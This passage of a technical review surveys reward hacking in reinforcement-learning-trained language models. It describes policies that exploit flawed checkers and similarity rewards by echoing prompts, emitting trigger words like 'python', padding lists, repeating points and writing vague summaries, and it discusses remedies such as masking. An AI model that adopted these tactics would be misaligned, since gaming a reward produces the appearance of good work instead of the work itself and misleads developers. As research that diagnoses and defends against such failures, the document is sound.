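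Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, a small but consistent scoring advantage can have a large effect on training. Variation in the other scores can hide a small advantage, and echoing the prompt may not become more common if it scores higher only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues found that "python" no longer caused a full collapse when the checker accepted it 80% of the time, and that the policy stopped exploiting it at 50%.

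Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with and without a KL penalty, using a small language model as the judge. Without the penalty, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, even though the judge was given the correct answer. They observed policies exploiting the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. Training with a rule-based checker instead produced about 73% with or without the penalty, so the penalty made up for much of the judge's weakness but not all of it.

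### A controlled demonstration from 2022

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trained policies against scorers with known flaws. Their main task was Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The policy received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to write the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the completed grid was valid.

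The classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The team planted 500 invalid grids among the ones labelled valid, or 0.05% of all the data. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier scored 99.3% on held-out grids, but those came from the same mislabelled data, so accepting an invalid grid that ended in 7 would have counted as correct. When the team tried 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, the classifier accepted every one.

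A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Under reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but the share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout. That ending was about 1,700 times as common in the policy's output as in the classifier's training data.

In another version, every label was correct. The classifier was trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, and its test accuracy was 99.9%. A valid grid never repeats a number in its last nine cells, while 99.9% of the invalid grids did, so checking those nine cells was almost enough to classify the data. In the first 1,500 training steps, the policy produced 133,283 outputs with no repeats in those cells, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The invalid ones received an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999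 for the valid ones, so getting the rest of the grid right added little reward.

The team also trained a Chinese-to-English translator, using a scorer trained on experts' annotations to predict which words in a translation were free of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, which is reasonable because an ellipsis is rarely a mistake. By the end of reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The translator's BLEU score was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 during it. In other training runs of the scorer and translator, the translator overused "conduct" or "in accordance with" instead. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such expression would lead a policy to find another, perhaps less obvious one.

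One of their summarisation runs used a reward similar to an entailment reward, from a classifier that predicted with 79% accuracy whether a summary was faithful to its article. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so it had no examples of how to score shorter ones. But even a perfect entailment classifier could accept a nearly empty summary.

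### What carries over to word overlap

The grids ending in 7 are the most dramatic of these results but the least like word overlap. Pang and colleagues planted a flaw that worked every time, whereas shared words raise cosine similarity by an amount that varies from text to text. The repeated numbers and the ellipses are better comparisons. Both were linked to quality in the scorer's data, as word overlap is, but became much weaker signs of it once a policy could produce them at will.

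The models were small, with 43,000 parameters in the Sudoku policies, 82.6 million in the translator and 406 million in the summariser. For Sudoku, the team also chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest measured reward, which favours exploitation of the reward, although a developer with no other measure of quality might do the same. The team set out to show that such failures can happen and left how easily they happen to later work. None of their runs rewarded similarity to the prompt.

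A policy that learns to use the prompt's words can also still reason. It could waste some words restating the dilemma and then give a good answer. The Sudoku runs cannot show when a policy would do this, because when the policy ended a grid in 7 to earn the reward, the grid was usually invalid.

### Which errors grow under GRPO

Recent experiments with much larger models separate random scoring errors from systematic ones, and they show why a scorer's overall error rate predicts so little. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker that makes random mistakes. Under GRPO, the policy improves as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones. Egashira and colleagues found similar tolerance in practice. When their checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. Accuracy fell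 to 0.6% when the checker instead accepted anything containing "python", because a policy can learn to trigger that error but not a random one. The pattern was the same with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The word "Certainly" did less damage, leaving Qwen3-1.7B at 64.3%. Policies that learned to write "Certainly" mostly went on to solve the problem, while those that learned "python" wrote code and invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a *conditional advantage*. If $S_t$ is the set of responses containing a trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $y$, then

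$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

A negative value means responses containing the trigger tend to be worse than the rest of their group. The table lists four three-word triggers for OLMo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the average reward a perfect checker would have given at the end of training.

| Trigger | Share of starting responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
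|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt's instruction to "reason step by step". Once the checker rewarded it, the policy stopped solving problems and repeated the prompt's instructions over and over. GRPO thus produced a prompt echo in a modern language model, although the team had planted the reward for those three words and gave it in full each time. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was rarer at the start, and it disappeared before the policy could exploit it.

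These results suggest that the effect of training on moral advice depends on what usually follows a restatement of the dilemma. If good reasoning usually follows, training might produce wordy but sound advice that stops improving. If usually nothing follows, the advice could collapse into restatements. An embedding reward makes this collapse more likely, because adding an argument in new words can lower the score.

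Some naturally occurring scoring errors do not grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in a published set of programming tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, these leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not increase over 800 steps. The errors were specific to particular tasks, so the policy could not exploit them on every task. Word overlap gives a policy more opportunity because every prompt contains words to copy.

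Adding a reward for the real task may not help either. Li and colleagues prove that when two rewards count equally, GRPO can settle on the one the policy earns more reliably, even if the policy initially favours the other. A response that echoes the prompt earns its similarity reward every time, while a reasoned response might reach the right decision only 90% of the time. In their experiments with mathematics and programming, giving the easier reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

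Policies have also learned to exploit flaws that arose naturally in learned scorers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based checkers for mathematics beat rule-based ones on fixed test sets but were easier to hack during training. Checkers that output a classification were much harder to hack than those that generated text, which is mildly encouraging for entailment classifiers. Gupta and Joshi also describe a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain depended on wording. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

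### When a shortcut only ties with a good answer

An echo may not even need to score higher than a good answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses a checker that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, called *hacks*. Let $G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct, hacked and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that group more likely. In an idealised form of training with no KL penalty, $q$ grows exactly when

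$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. In the shop dilemma, learning to prefer relevant answers to off-topic ones could make the policy use more words such as "brother" and "manager", which would favour echoes even more than correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

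The run in which correctness fell to 2.2% tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace digits according to rules, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. Before GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. Correct responses and hacks earned the same reward, so the KL formula predicts that the ratio between them would stay the same, but training ended with about 97% hacks. The formula treats each response separately, but a policy's responses share parameters, so reinforcing one can make another more or less likely.

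The paper also proves that such a failure cannot be detected from even a complete training record, because the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would look the same if every accepted response were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses against the true answers and used the results to correct the updates, the policy reached 95.2% correctness.

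## What happened when policies were trained on these rewards

The most direct evidence comes from Roit and colleagues, who trained summarisers using an entailment classifier's score as the reward and measured copying before and after training. Their largest policy copied slightly more afterwards, but the bigger change was that it left out more information.

### Summaries trained on entailment

The articles came from XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news stories. The first sentence of each story serves as the summary and the rest as the source. First sentences often contain facts that the rest of the story doesn't repeat, and earlier research found that only 20% of the summaries follow from their articles. A policy trained to imitate these summaries therefore learns to add unsupported details.

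The largest policy and the classifier each had 11 billion parameters. A weight $\alpha$ set the balance between the entailment reward and the KL penalty:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log\Pr(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The team used $\alpha=0.2$ for a strong penalty and $\alpha=0.1$ for a weak one, and sampled at a higher temperature in the weak setting. The values in the last two rows of the table are average length times average coverage, so they are approximate.

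| | Before RL | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words matching the article | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Other words | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

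Roit and colleagues conclude from the low density that the policies did not resort to copying text. They read the rise in coverage as a sign that the policies used more of the article's vocabulary and invented less.

The word counts suggest that coverage rose under the weak penalty because the policy cut words that weren't in the article faster than words that were. The number of article words in the average summary fell from 15.0 to 13.3. Dividing density by coverage gives the average length of the copied run that a copied word belongs to, and this grew only from about 1.1 words to 1.3. The same calculation gives 10.1 words for the echo of the shop dilemma.

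The human ratings suggest that most of the improvement was real. Under the weak penalty, the classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the human figure by 29. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the gap between these gains would probably be much larger. Three people judged each of 100 summaries and had to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article, which helps explain why the human figures are so much lower than the classifier's. They also judged more of the summaries to be concise (61% instead of 35%) and to cover the important points (78% instead of 62%).

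The form of the reward helps explain why copying stayed rare. Putting it into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The exponent is 4 under the strong penalty and 9 under the weak one. Suppose the classifier gives a copied sentence an entailment probability of 0.99, a faithful paraphrase 0.95 and a summary with an invented detail 0.10. At the optimum for the weak penalty, the odds of the copy relative to the paraphrase are only 1.4 times their starting value, while the odds of the paraphrase relative to the summary with the invented detail are about 630 million times their starting value. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the reward pushes the policy almost entirely toward removing unsupported details. A plain cosine reward doesn't level off this way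 near its maximum, so it would keep rising as the output got closer to a copy.

The changes that Roit and colleagues found by hand fit this account. They compared 60 summaries from the strong-penalty run before and after their label flipped between checkpoints, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In 16, it had changed the main claim, and in eight it had swapped one person or detail for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way. Crowd workers also made sentences vaguer when they wrote entailed examples for SNLI, so vagueness may raise a classifier's score both because vague claims are less likely to be wrong and because they look like entailment.

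XSum is a weak test of whether an entailment reward amplifies copying, because the policy seldom copied long runs to begin with. The team also trained on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts and summaries. There the starting policy had a coverage of 91.4% and a density of 3.86, and its copied words typically belonged to runs of about four. After training with the weak penalty, coverage was 92.9% and density 4.14. This is better evidence that an entailment reward need not greatly amplify copying, because there was plenty of copied text to reinforce. But the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the summaries before training, so there was little reward left to gain.

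A summary can lose every unsupported detail and still be good, whereas moral advice would lose its reasons and its decision.

### Shorter and vaguer summaries

Roit and colleagues trained policies of several sizes with the same settings. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, raised its entailment rate by writing summaries half as long as the references. Average summary length changed only slightly for the policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

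The team suggests two reasons. Larger policies may be better at satisfying the classifier while still summarising, and a larger starting model may give a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty more effective against them. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because it changed the sizes of the policy and its starting model together. Even the largest policy wrote shorter summaries as the penalty weakened.

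Summaries also became shorter in a second set of experiments on XSum, in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained a 770-million-parameter policy against entailment classifiers. Length fell rapidly, as did the share of summaries that contained a number. In the earlier work, the length of a same-sized policy's summaries had barely changed, so policy size alone doesn't determine whether summaries get shorter. The classifiers were much smaller in the second set of experiments, which may have contributed to the difference.

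Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an *ensemble*, a group of scorers whose scores are combined, would prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five models from different random seeds, turned each into an entailment classifier and averaged their scores. Averaging should make it harder for a policy to exploit one classifier's mistake if the other four don't share it. For entailment, the ensemble helped only a little. Policies trained on each of the five classifiers dropped numbers and shortened their summaries, and so did the policy trained on the average.

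This is to be expected if the classifiers were mostly right. Leaving out a figure doesn't make a summary false, so five accurate classifiers will all accept the shorter version. An ensemble could still help with errors that vary between seeds, like those behind the wide range of HANS scores among the 100 BERT classifiers, but not when every member judges entailment correctly, because entailment doesn't measure a summary's quality.

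On TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues used a different reward, a model trained to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The summaries became about twice as long. The longest common subsequence between summary and post also doubled, which they describe as more copying from the input. People's preferences in the training data slightly favored copying, and reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated that tendency.

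However, this measurement exaggerates the change. A common subsequence keeps characters in order but can skip over others, so it tends to grow with the summary even if the share of the summary that is copied doesn't increase. Since the subsequence and the summary both doubled in length, that share may have hardly changed. The effect on length is clearer, because an entailment reward on the same dataset had made summaries slightly shorter, from 27.7 words to 26.6.

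### Copying in dialogue, paraphrase and style transfer

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, combined an entailment reward with a cosine reward. They trained a chatbot to stay in character. Its prompt contained four or five facts about a persona, such as "i hate my job", along with the conversation so far. For persona facts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and response $r$, the entailment part of the reward was

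$$R_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\Pr(\text{entailment}\mid f_i,r)-2\Pr(\text{contradiction}\mid f_i,r)\Big].$$

The paper warns that a policy can maximise $R_1$ just by repeating the persona's facts and ignoring what the other speaker said, and gives an example. To prevent this, the team added the cosine similarity between the response and the other speaker's last message, a fluency score from a language model, and a penalty for repeated words. The entailment term had a weight of 0.40 and the cosine term 0.16.

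The cosine part, like the entailment part, rewards copying, since repeating the other speaker's message would earn the maximum score. But the two parts reward copying different texts. A response that repeats the persona fact "i hate my job" probably has a low similarity to a question about pets, and a response that repeats the question isn't entailed by any persona fact. Combining the two parts lowers the reward for pure copying, although a policy could still score well by joining a piece of a persona fact to a piece of the other speaker's message.

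The combined reward seems to have made the policy more consistent with its persona. People judged 52.7% of its responses consistent after training, compared with 43.7% before, and rated them slightly higher for coherence and fluency. The responses also became a little more similar to human replies, which Mesgar and colleagues take as evidence that the policy wasn't just repeating persona facts or earlier messages.

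That inference is shaky. The people who wrote the reference conversations had been told to get to know each other while playing their personas, so good replies in this dataset restate persona facts too. The underlying chatbot also had a filter that blocked it from copying word sequences directly from the persona and the conversation, which could have hidden an increase in verbatim copying. In one of the team's examples, the other speaker asks "hi, want to be friends?" and the trained policy answers that it is 40. The answer matches a fact in its persona, but the other speaker hadn't asked its age.

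**Paraphrase systems** face the problem most directly, because their output is scored against the input itself. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewards cosine similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase. An exact copy would have a cosine of 1, so the similarity reward counts only between a lower limit, which excludes unrelated sentences, and an upper limit, which excludes copies. A separate reward encourages words that aren't in the input. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) applies thresholds to its scores in the same way and notes that copying the input is not paraphrasing.

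Developers set these limits as a precaution against copying, so the limits do not show that a policy had learned to copy. Near-copies can also score below an upper limit. If the limit were 0.95, changing one word in a ten-word sentence would lower the cosine to 0.90 under the word-averaging model, and the near-copy would earn more similarity reward than a real paraphrase.

Near-copying appears in work on style transfer, where a system rewrites a text in another style, for example turning a negative review into a positive one, while keeping the rest of the content. The usual tests are a style classifier, a fluency score and a measure of overlap with the input. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) describes how systems can do well on all three by changing the input just enough to trick the classifier. Leaving the rest unchanged helps the fluency and overlap scores. This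 doesn't establish that a similarity reward caused the behaviour, but such a reward would create the same incentive.

A policy could easily use the same trick when giving moral advice. If one reward checked for a clear decision and another measured similarity to the prompt, the policy could satisfy both by repeating the shop dilemma and adding "Tell her", without giving a reason.

### Rewards for matching a reference

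Several runs from 2025 and 2026 rewarded similarity to a reference instead of to the prompt. Not all of them used embeddings, but they show how policies behave when the reward depends on how much of a target they match.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two chatbot responses, write a critique and choose the better response. A model could often choose correctly for bad reasons, so the team added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. GPT-5-mini extracted the points and compared them.

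The first version measured *recall*, the share of the human's points that the policy also made. The policy learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. Before training, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, recall over all of the human's points had agreed with hand labels on 46 of 49 critiques, more than any other measure the team tried. But those critiques came from existing models, which had not been trained on a reward that favored writing extra ones.

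The team switched to F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the policy's points that match the human's. Suppose the human makes four points and the policy lists 20, including those four. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the long list would get no reward.

Another weakness appeared late in longer training runs. The policy's responses became very long and repeated identical critiques, while the reward for choosing the better response declined. By then the reward also relied on a second model that predicted the similarity score where no human critique existed. The paper doesn't explain why repetition raised the reward, but a counting error could produce this effect. Suppose the policy makes five points and two of them match the human's four. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44, just too low. If the policy writes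 each matching point five times and the scorer counts every copy, precision becomes 10/13 and F1 rises to 0.61. Wang and colleagues responded by telling GPT-5-mini to check for repeated arguments first.

The finished system also gives some evidence against the worry about stock phrases. Its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a policy rewarded only for choosing correctly. It used "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often and words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. Longer critiques would contain more different words anyway, but length wouldn't explain the shift away from generic praise. Each human critique is about one particular pair of responses, so generic wording matches it poorly. Human arguments about particular dilemmas might likewise discourage stock moral phrasing, and a short list of general principles would probably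 encourage it, but these experiments didn't test either idea.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler form of the problem. Its policy named the emotions a person showed in a video, and the reward compared those words with an annotator's, using charts that group related emotions. Using a synonym didn't change the score, but each additional emotion gave the policy another chance to match, so it learned to write long lists.

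The team multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the policy's list was longer than the annotator's. With $n$ words from the policy and $m$ from the annotator, they tried

$$P_1=\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{m}{n},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log m}{\log n}.$$

When the policy answers with nine words and the annotator used three, the penalties leave 14%, 33% and 50% of the reward. All three stopped the policy from producing long lists, although the strictest, $P_1$, made the reward deteriorate during training. Test scores were 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the penalties and 68.39 without one. The test used the same kind of matching as the reward, so the policy that padded its answers scored highest, and a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have kept it.

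A reward that checks whether moral advice mentions the relevant values could fail in the same way. A response that lists honesty, loyalty, fairness, trust and compassion is likely to include whichever value the reference discusses, even if it contains no judgment about which should take priority.

The Tibetan experiments by Zhang and colleagues are closer to the rewards at issue because they used the cosine between sentence embeddings. Their results are somewhat reassuring, since a cosine reward evidently doesn't have to make a policy imitate the reference's wording. On headlines, supervised training produced more word overlap with the references than the cosine reward did (ROUGE-L of 0.310 compared with 0.253), but GPT-5.2 preferred the cosine-trained policy's headlines in 51.2% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 35.1%. On translation, GPT-5.2 preferred the supervised model, 59.2%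 to 33.5%.

Adding BLEU, which explicitly rewards shared word sequences, made the translations worse. Their average cosine similarity with the reference was 0.716 when the reward combined embedding similarity with the check for mixed scripts, and 0.618 with BLEU added. Adding a reward for keeping to a set length didn't improve quality and lowered scores on a Chinese reading test by about two points.

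When Zhang and colleagues kept BLEU and the cosine but removed the script check, the average cosine fell from 0.559 to 0.231. This complicates their description of mixed Tibetan and Chinese as reward hacking, because a policy that had learned to exploit the cosine should have ended with a high one. Mixing languages may have been a breakdown in training as much as a successful way to raise the reward. The stray words could also have come from the sentence the policy was supposed to translate, which would make them a kind of prompt echo. Zhang and colleagues didn't report where the words came from or measure copying from the article in the headline task.

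Plashchinsky used cosine similarity as the whole reward, but with small GPT-2 policies and simple tasks. In one task, the policy had to turn a happy sentence into a sad one. A stronger model's instructions gave the example of changing "I feel confident about my future" to "I feel unsure and scared about my future". The two sentences share five words, so under the word-averaging model an unchanged copy of the happy sentence would have a cosine of 5/√(6 × 8) = 0.72 with the sad one. The reward was the cosine raised to the fourth power, so the copy's reward would be 0.27.

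The policy's average reward quickly rose to about 0.4, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.80, and stayed there. Its *entropy*, which measures how varied its word choices are for a given prompt, fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky describes the policy as finding a family of negative rewrites early and using it for the rest of training, and warns that generic or templated responses can score well without meeting a task's other requirements. Low entropy is consistent with such a template but doesn't prove it, because a policy can give one fixed answer to each prompt and still answer different prompts differently. The KL penalty was also very light (a coefficient of 0.00005), so this run is weak evidence about policies trained under a normal penalty. The study didn't measure how much of each prompt the policy repeated.

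None of these runs trained a policy on moral dilemmas with an embedding reward and then measured how much it repeated the prompt. An and Du's experiments are the closest in subject, but they rewarded keywords. The idea that a cosine reward would teach a policy to restate a moral question is therefore still based only on how embedding models score fixed texts.

### Copying, shortening, padding and repetition

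These failures are worth distinguishing because they show up differently and fixing one can make another worse. The table shows an invented example of each for the shop dilemma, using the dilemma as the source text for coverage and density.

| Failure | Response | Words | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The echo of the dilemma | 25 | 0.80 | 8.08 |
| Shortening | "Someone took money." | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
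| Padding | "Honesty, loyalty, fairness, trust, duty, compassion and courage all matter here." | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repetition | "I would tell her. I would tell her. I would tell her." | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two responses have similar coverage but differ in density. The shortened response has high coverage only because it contains so little, which is roughly what happened in the XSum runs. Neither measure detects the padded response, since none of its words come from the prompt, and neither counts how often the last response repeats itself.

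Different rewards also favour different failures. An entailment reward with the source as premise penalises every unsupported claim, so it favours short and vague responses. A recall reward rises with each additional match and does not penalise text that matches nothing, so it favours padding. Repetition raises the reward when a scorer counts the same point more than once. Copying raises the reward most when the input is itself the target text, as in paraphrase, or when a small edit can satisfy every other part of the reward.

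A length penalty worked against the lists of emotions, but it would have been the wrong remedy for the summaries that lost their numbers. Under an entailment reward, a policy could pad a summary to a minimum length by copying another sentence from the source or repeating one it had already written, since both follow from the source. A better remedy for shortening is to reward the information the summary should contain, although a reward based on recall would then need a check on precision.

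Counting each point only once removes the benefit of exact repetition but doesn't stop padding. The emotion reward already ignored synonyms, and the policy kept adding words because they weren't penalized. An upper limit on similarity to the prompt discourages exact copies of it. The same limit on similarity to a reference answer would also withhold reward from a response that was right for the same reasons and happened to use the same words.

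A KL penalty restrains all four, but only by keeping the policy close to its starting point. In the XSum runs, the strong penalty preserved more of the summaries' original length but lost more than half of the improvement that people saw in factual accuracy. Ignoring the article's words when scoring those summaries would have helped even less, because the policy earned reward mainly by leaving things out.

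## Removing the prompt's words before scoring

A developer can remove the prompt's words from a response before scoring it, so that repeating them earns no reward. Software for grading students was the first to use this technique, called *masking*. Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (2011), in *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures*, deleted each question's words from the answers because repeating a question is easy and doesn't show that a student understands it. *An Iterative Transfer Learning Based Ensemble Technique for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2016) calls such repetition "parrot answering". *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods* (2018) also ignores words from the question, because almost all the students used them.

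One question in the 2011 data was "What is the role of a prototype program in problem solving?" A student answered, "A prototype program is used in problem solving to collect data for the problem." Removing the question's words leaves "used to collect data for", which is all the student added. The two graders gave the answer 1 and 2 out of 5.

### From a response to a masked response

The program first splits both texts into words and *lemmatises* them, converting each word to its dictionary form so that "took" matches "take". Lemmatising won't match "repayment" to "pay", because those are separate dictionary words.

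The developer then decides which of the prompt's words to remove from the response. Removing all of them would delete even "you" and "on" from the reasoned response to the shop dilemma. Removing only content words, which carry most of the meaning, would keep those small words. The dilemma has 13 content words: brother, take, cash, shop, work, say, pay, back, Friday, manager, ask, money and tell. Removing only names would change almost nothing here, since the dilemma identifies people by their roles.

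Another option is to remove only runs of several words copied in order. One reason to prefer this, given by Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, is that a system that can't reuse any word of "I like apples and oranges" can't write "I like oranges and apples", a valid paraphrase.

Finally, the program deletes each matching word or replaces it with a blank symbol or a *typed placeholder* that gives the word's category. The table shows some of these choices.

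| Treatment | Echo | Reasoned response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete shared content words | Your from the where you both, and you face a dilemma because your has you who it. | If you stay silent, a blameless colleague remains under suspicion, and repayment on would not undo that. I would let him confess tonight, and her myself if he refuses. |
| Delete shared runs of three or more words | and you face a dilemma because it. | Unchanged |
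| Replace shared nouns with placeholders | Your PERSON-1 took THING-1 from the PLACE-1 where you both work, and you face a dilemma because your PERSON-2 has asked you who took it. | "Friday" becomes DATE-1 |

Deleting the prompt's words from responses should stop the policy from gaining anything by restating the prompt, as the word-averaging model illustrates. In the earlier example with a 20-word reference, an echo of the 12 words it shared with the prompt scored 0.77, an answer containing the other eight scored 0.40, and the two together scored 0.79. After deletion, the echo is empty, and the answer scores 0.40 with or without the echo in front of it.

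Deleting the same words from the reference raises the answer's score to 8/√(8 × 20) = 0.63. In this model, every response's score rises by the same factor, so GRPO's advantages don't change. A response that only echoes the prompt is empty after its words are removed. It needs a separate rule, such as a reward of zero, because a transformer can return a vector even for an empty text.

Replacing the prompt's words with placeholders can bring the overlap back. If "brother" becomes PERSON-1 in both the echo and the reference, the two texts still match at that position. If every shared word had its own placeholder, the words would be renamed but would still match, and the echo would score 0.77 again.

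These calculations are derivations from a simple model, and no training run has tested them.

### Published tests of masking

Mohler and colleagues tested masking, which deletes the question's words before scoring, on 2,273 answers to 80 questions, using eleven measures of similarity to a reference answer. Masking raised the correlation between similarity and human grades for all eleven measures, by 0.019 on average. The largest gain, from 0.281 to 0.327, was for a measure that gives rare words more weight. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that resembles an embedding reward because it compares one vector per answer, improved only from 0.328 to 0.335. For five measures, though, the typical error in the predicted grade increased slightly.

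Sultan, Salazar and Sumner (2016), in *Fast and Easy Short Answer Grading with High Accuracy*, trained a model to predict the same grades from several similarity scores, including the cosine between summed word embeddings. They calculated the scores both with the question's words and with those words removed (masked). The model's predictions correlated with the grades at 0.592. The correlation fell to 0.571 without the masked scores, but only to 0.586 without the embedding scores. These results support adding a masked score to an ordinary one, but don't show that a masked score works well alone.

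For entailment, *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier to decide whether evidence supports a claim. It masked names and numbers in several ways, whether or not the claim and evidence shared them, and retrained the classifier each time. The datasets were FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) and the Fake News Challenge (FNC). The figures are accuracies in percent. The 41 is inferred from the improvement the paper reports.

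| Text given to the classifier | FEVER, tested on FEVER | FEVER, tested on FNC | FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 48.9 | about 41 |
| Names and numbers deleted | 75.3 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
| Replaced by type, such as "person" | 76.2 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Replaced by type, with matching labels for names in both texts | 82.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| The same, with other words also replaced by broad categories | 75.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 |

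Deletion gave worse results than the original text in all three tests, even though the classifier had trained on text with the same deletions. Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking approaches improved accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset, but only the matching labels improved it in both directions.

Matching labels indicate that the claim and the evidence mention the same person or organisation. Adding that information to the plain type labels raised accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset by 7 points in one direction of transfer and 11 in the other. Some overlap is therefore real evidence, since a claim about one airline needs evidence about that airline. But these labels would also preserve much of the overlap that a developer wants to keep out of the reward.

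None of these tests trained a policy. The students wrote for human graders and had no reason to try thousands of wordings against a similarity score, as a policy does during training. Masking could therefore help more in training than it did in these tests, but a policy could also find and exploit weaknesses in the masking.

### What masking removes by mistake

Most scorers were not trained on sentences with words removed, so unless a developer retrains the scorer, its response to "and her myself if he refuses" is hard to predict. A classifier still has to return probabilities for such a fragment, and it may base them on the small words that remain. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, language models kept much of their accuracy on MNLI sentences with every noun removed.

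Grammatical placeholders reduce this problem. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) has rules for replacing names with phrases such as "the man" or "the organization". The rules treat a personal title as part of the name, so "Dr. Smith" becomes "the doctor" rather than "Dr. the man". But substitution that ignores context can still produce awkward sentences, as *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) found when a program replaced placeholders with the original values.

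**Masking can remove the response's decision.** Moral dilemmas often state the available actions. If the shop dilemma ended "Do you tell her or stay silent?", deleting the shared content words would turn "I would tell her" into "I would her" and "I would stay silent" into "I would". The text left to score would no longer include the recommended action. A developer who uses masking would need to score the decision separately on the original response.

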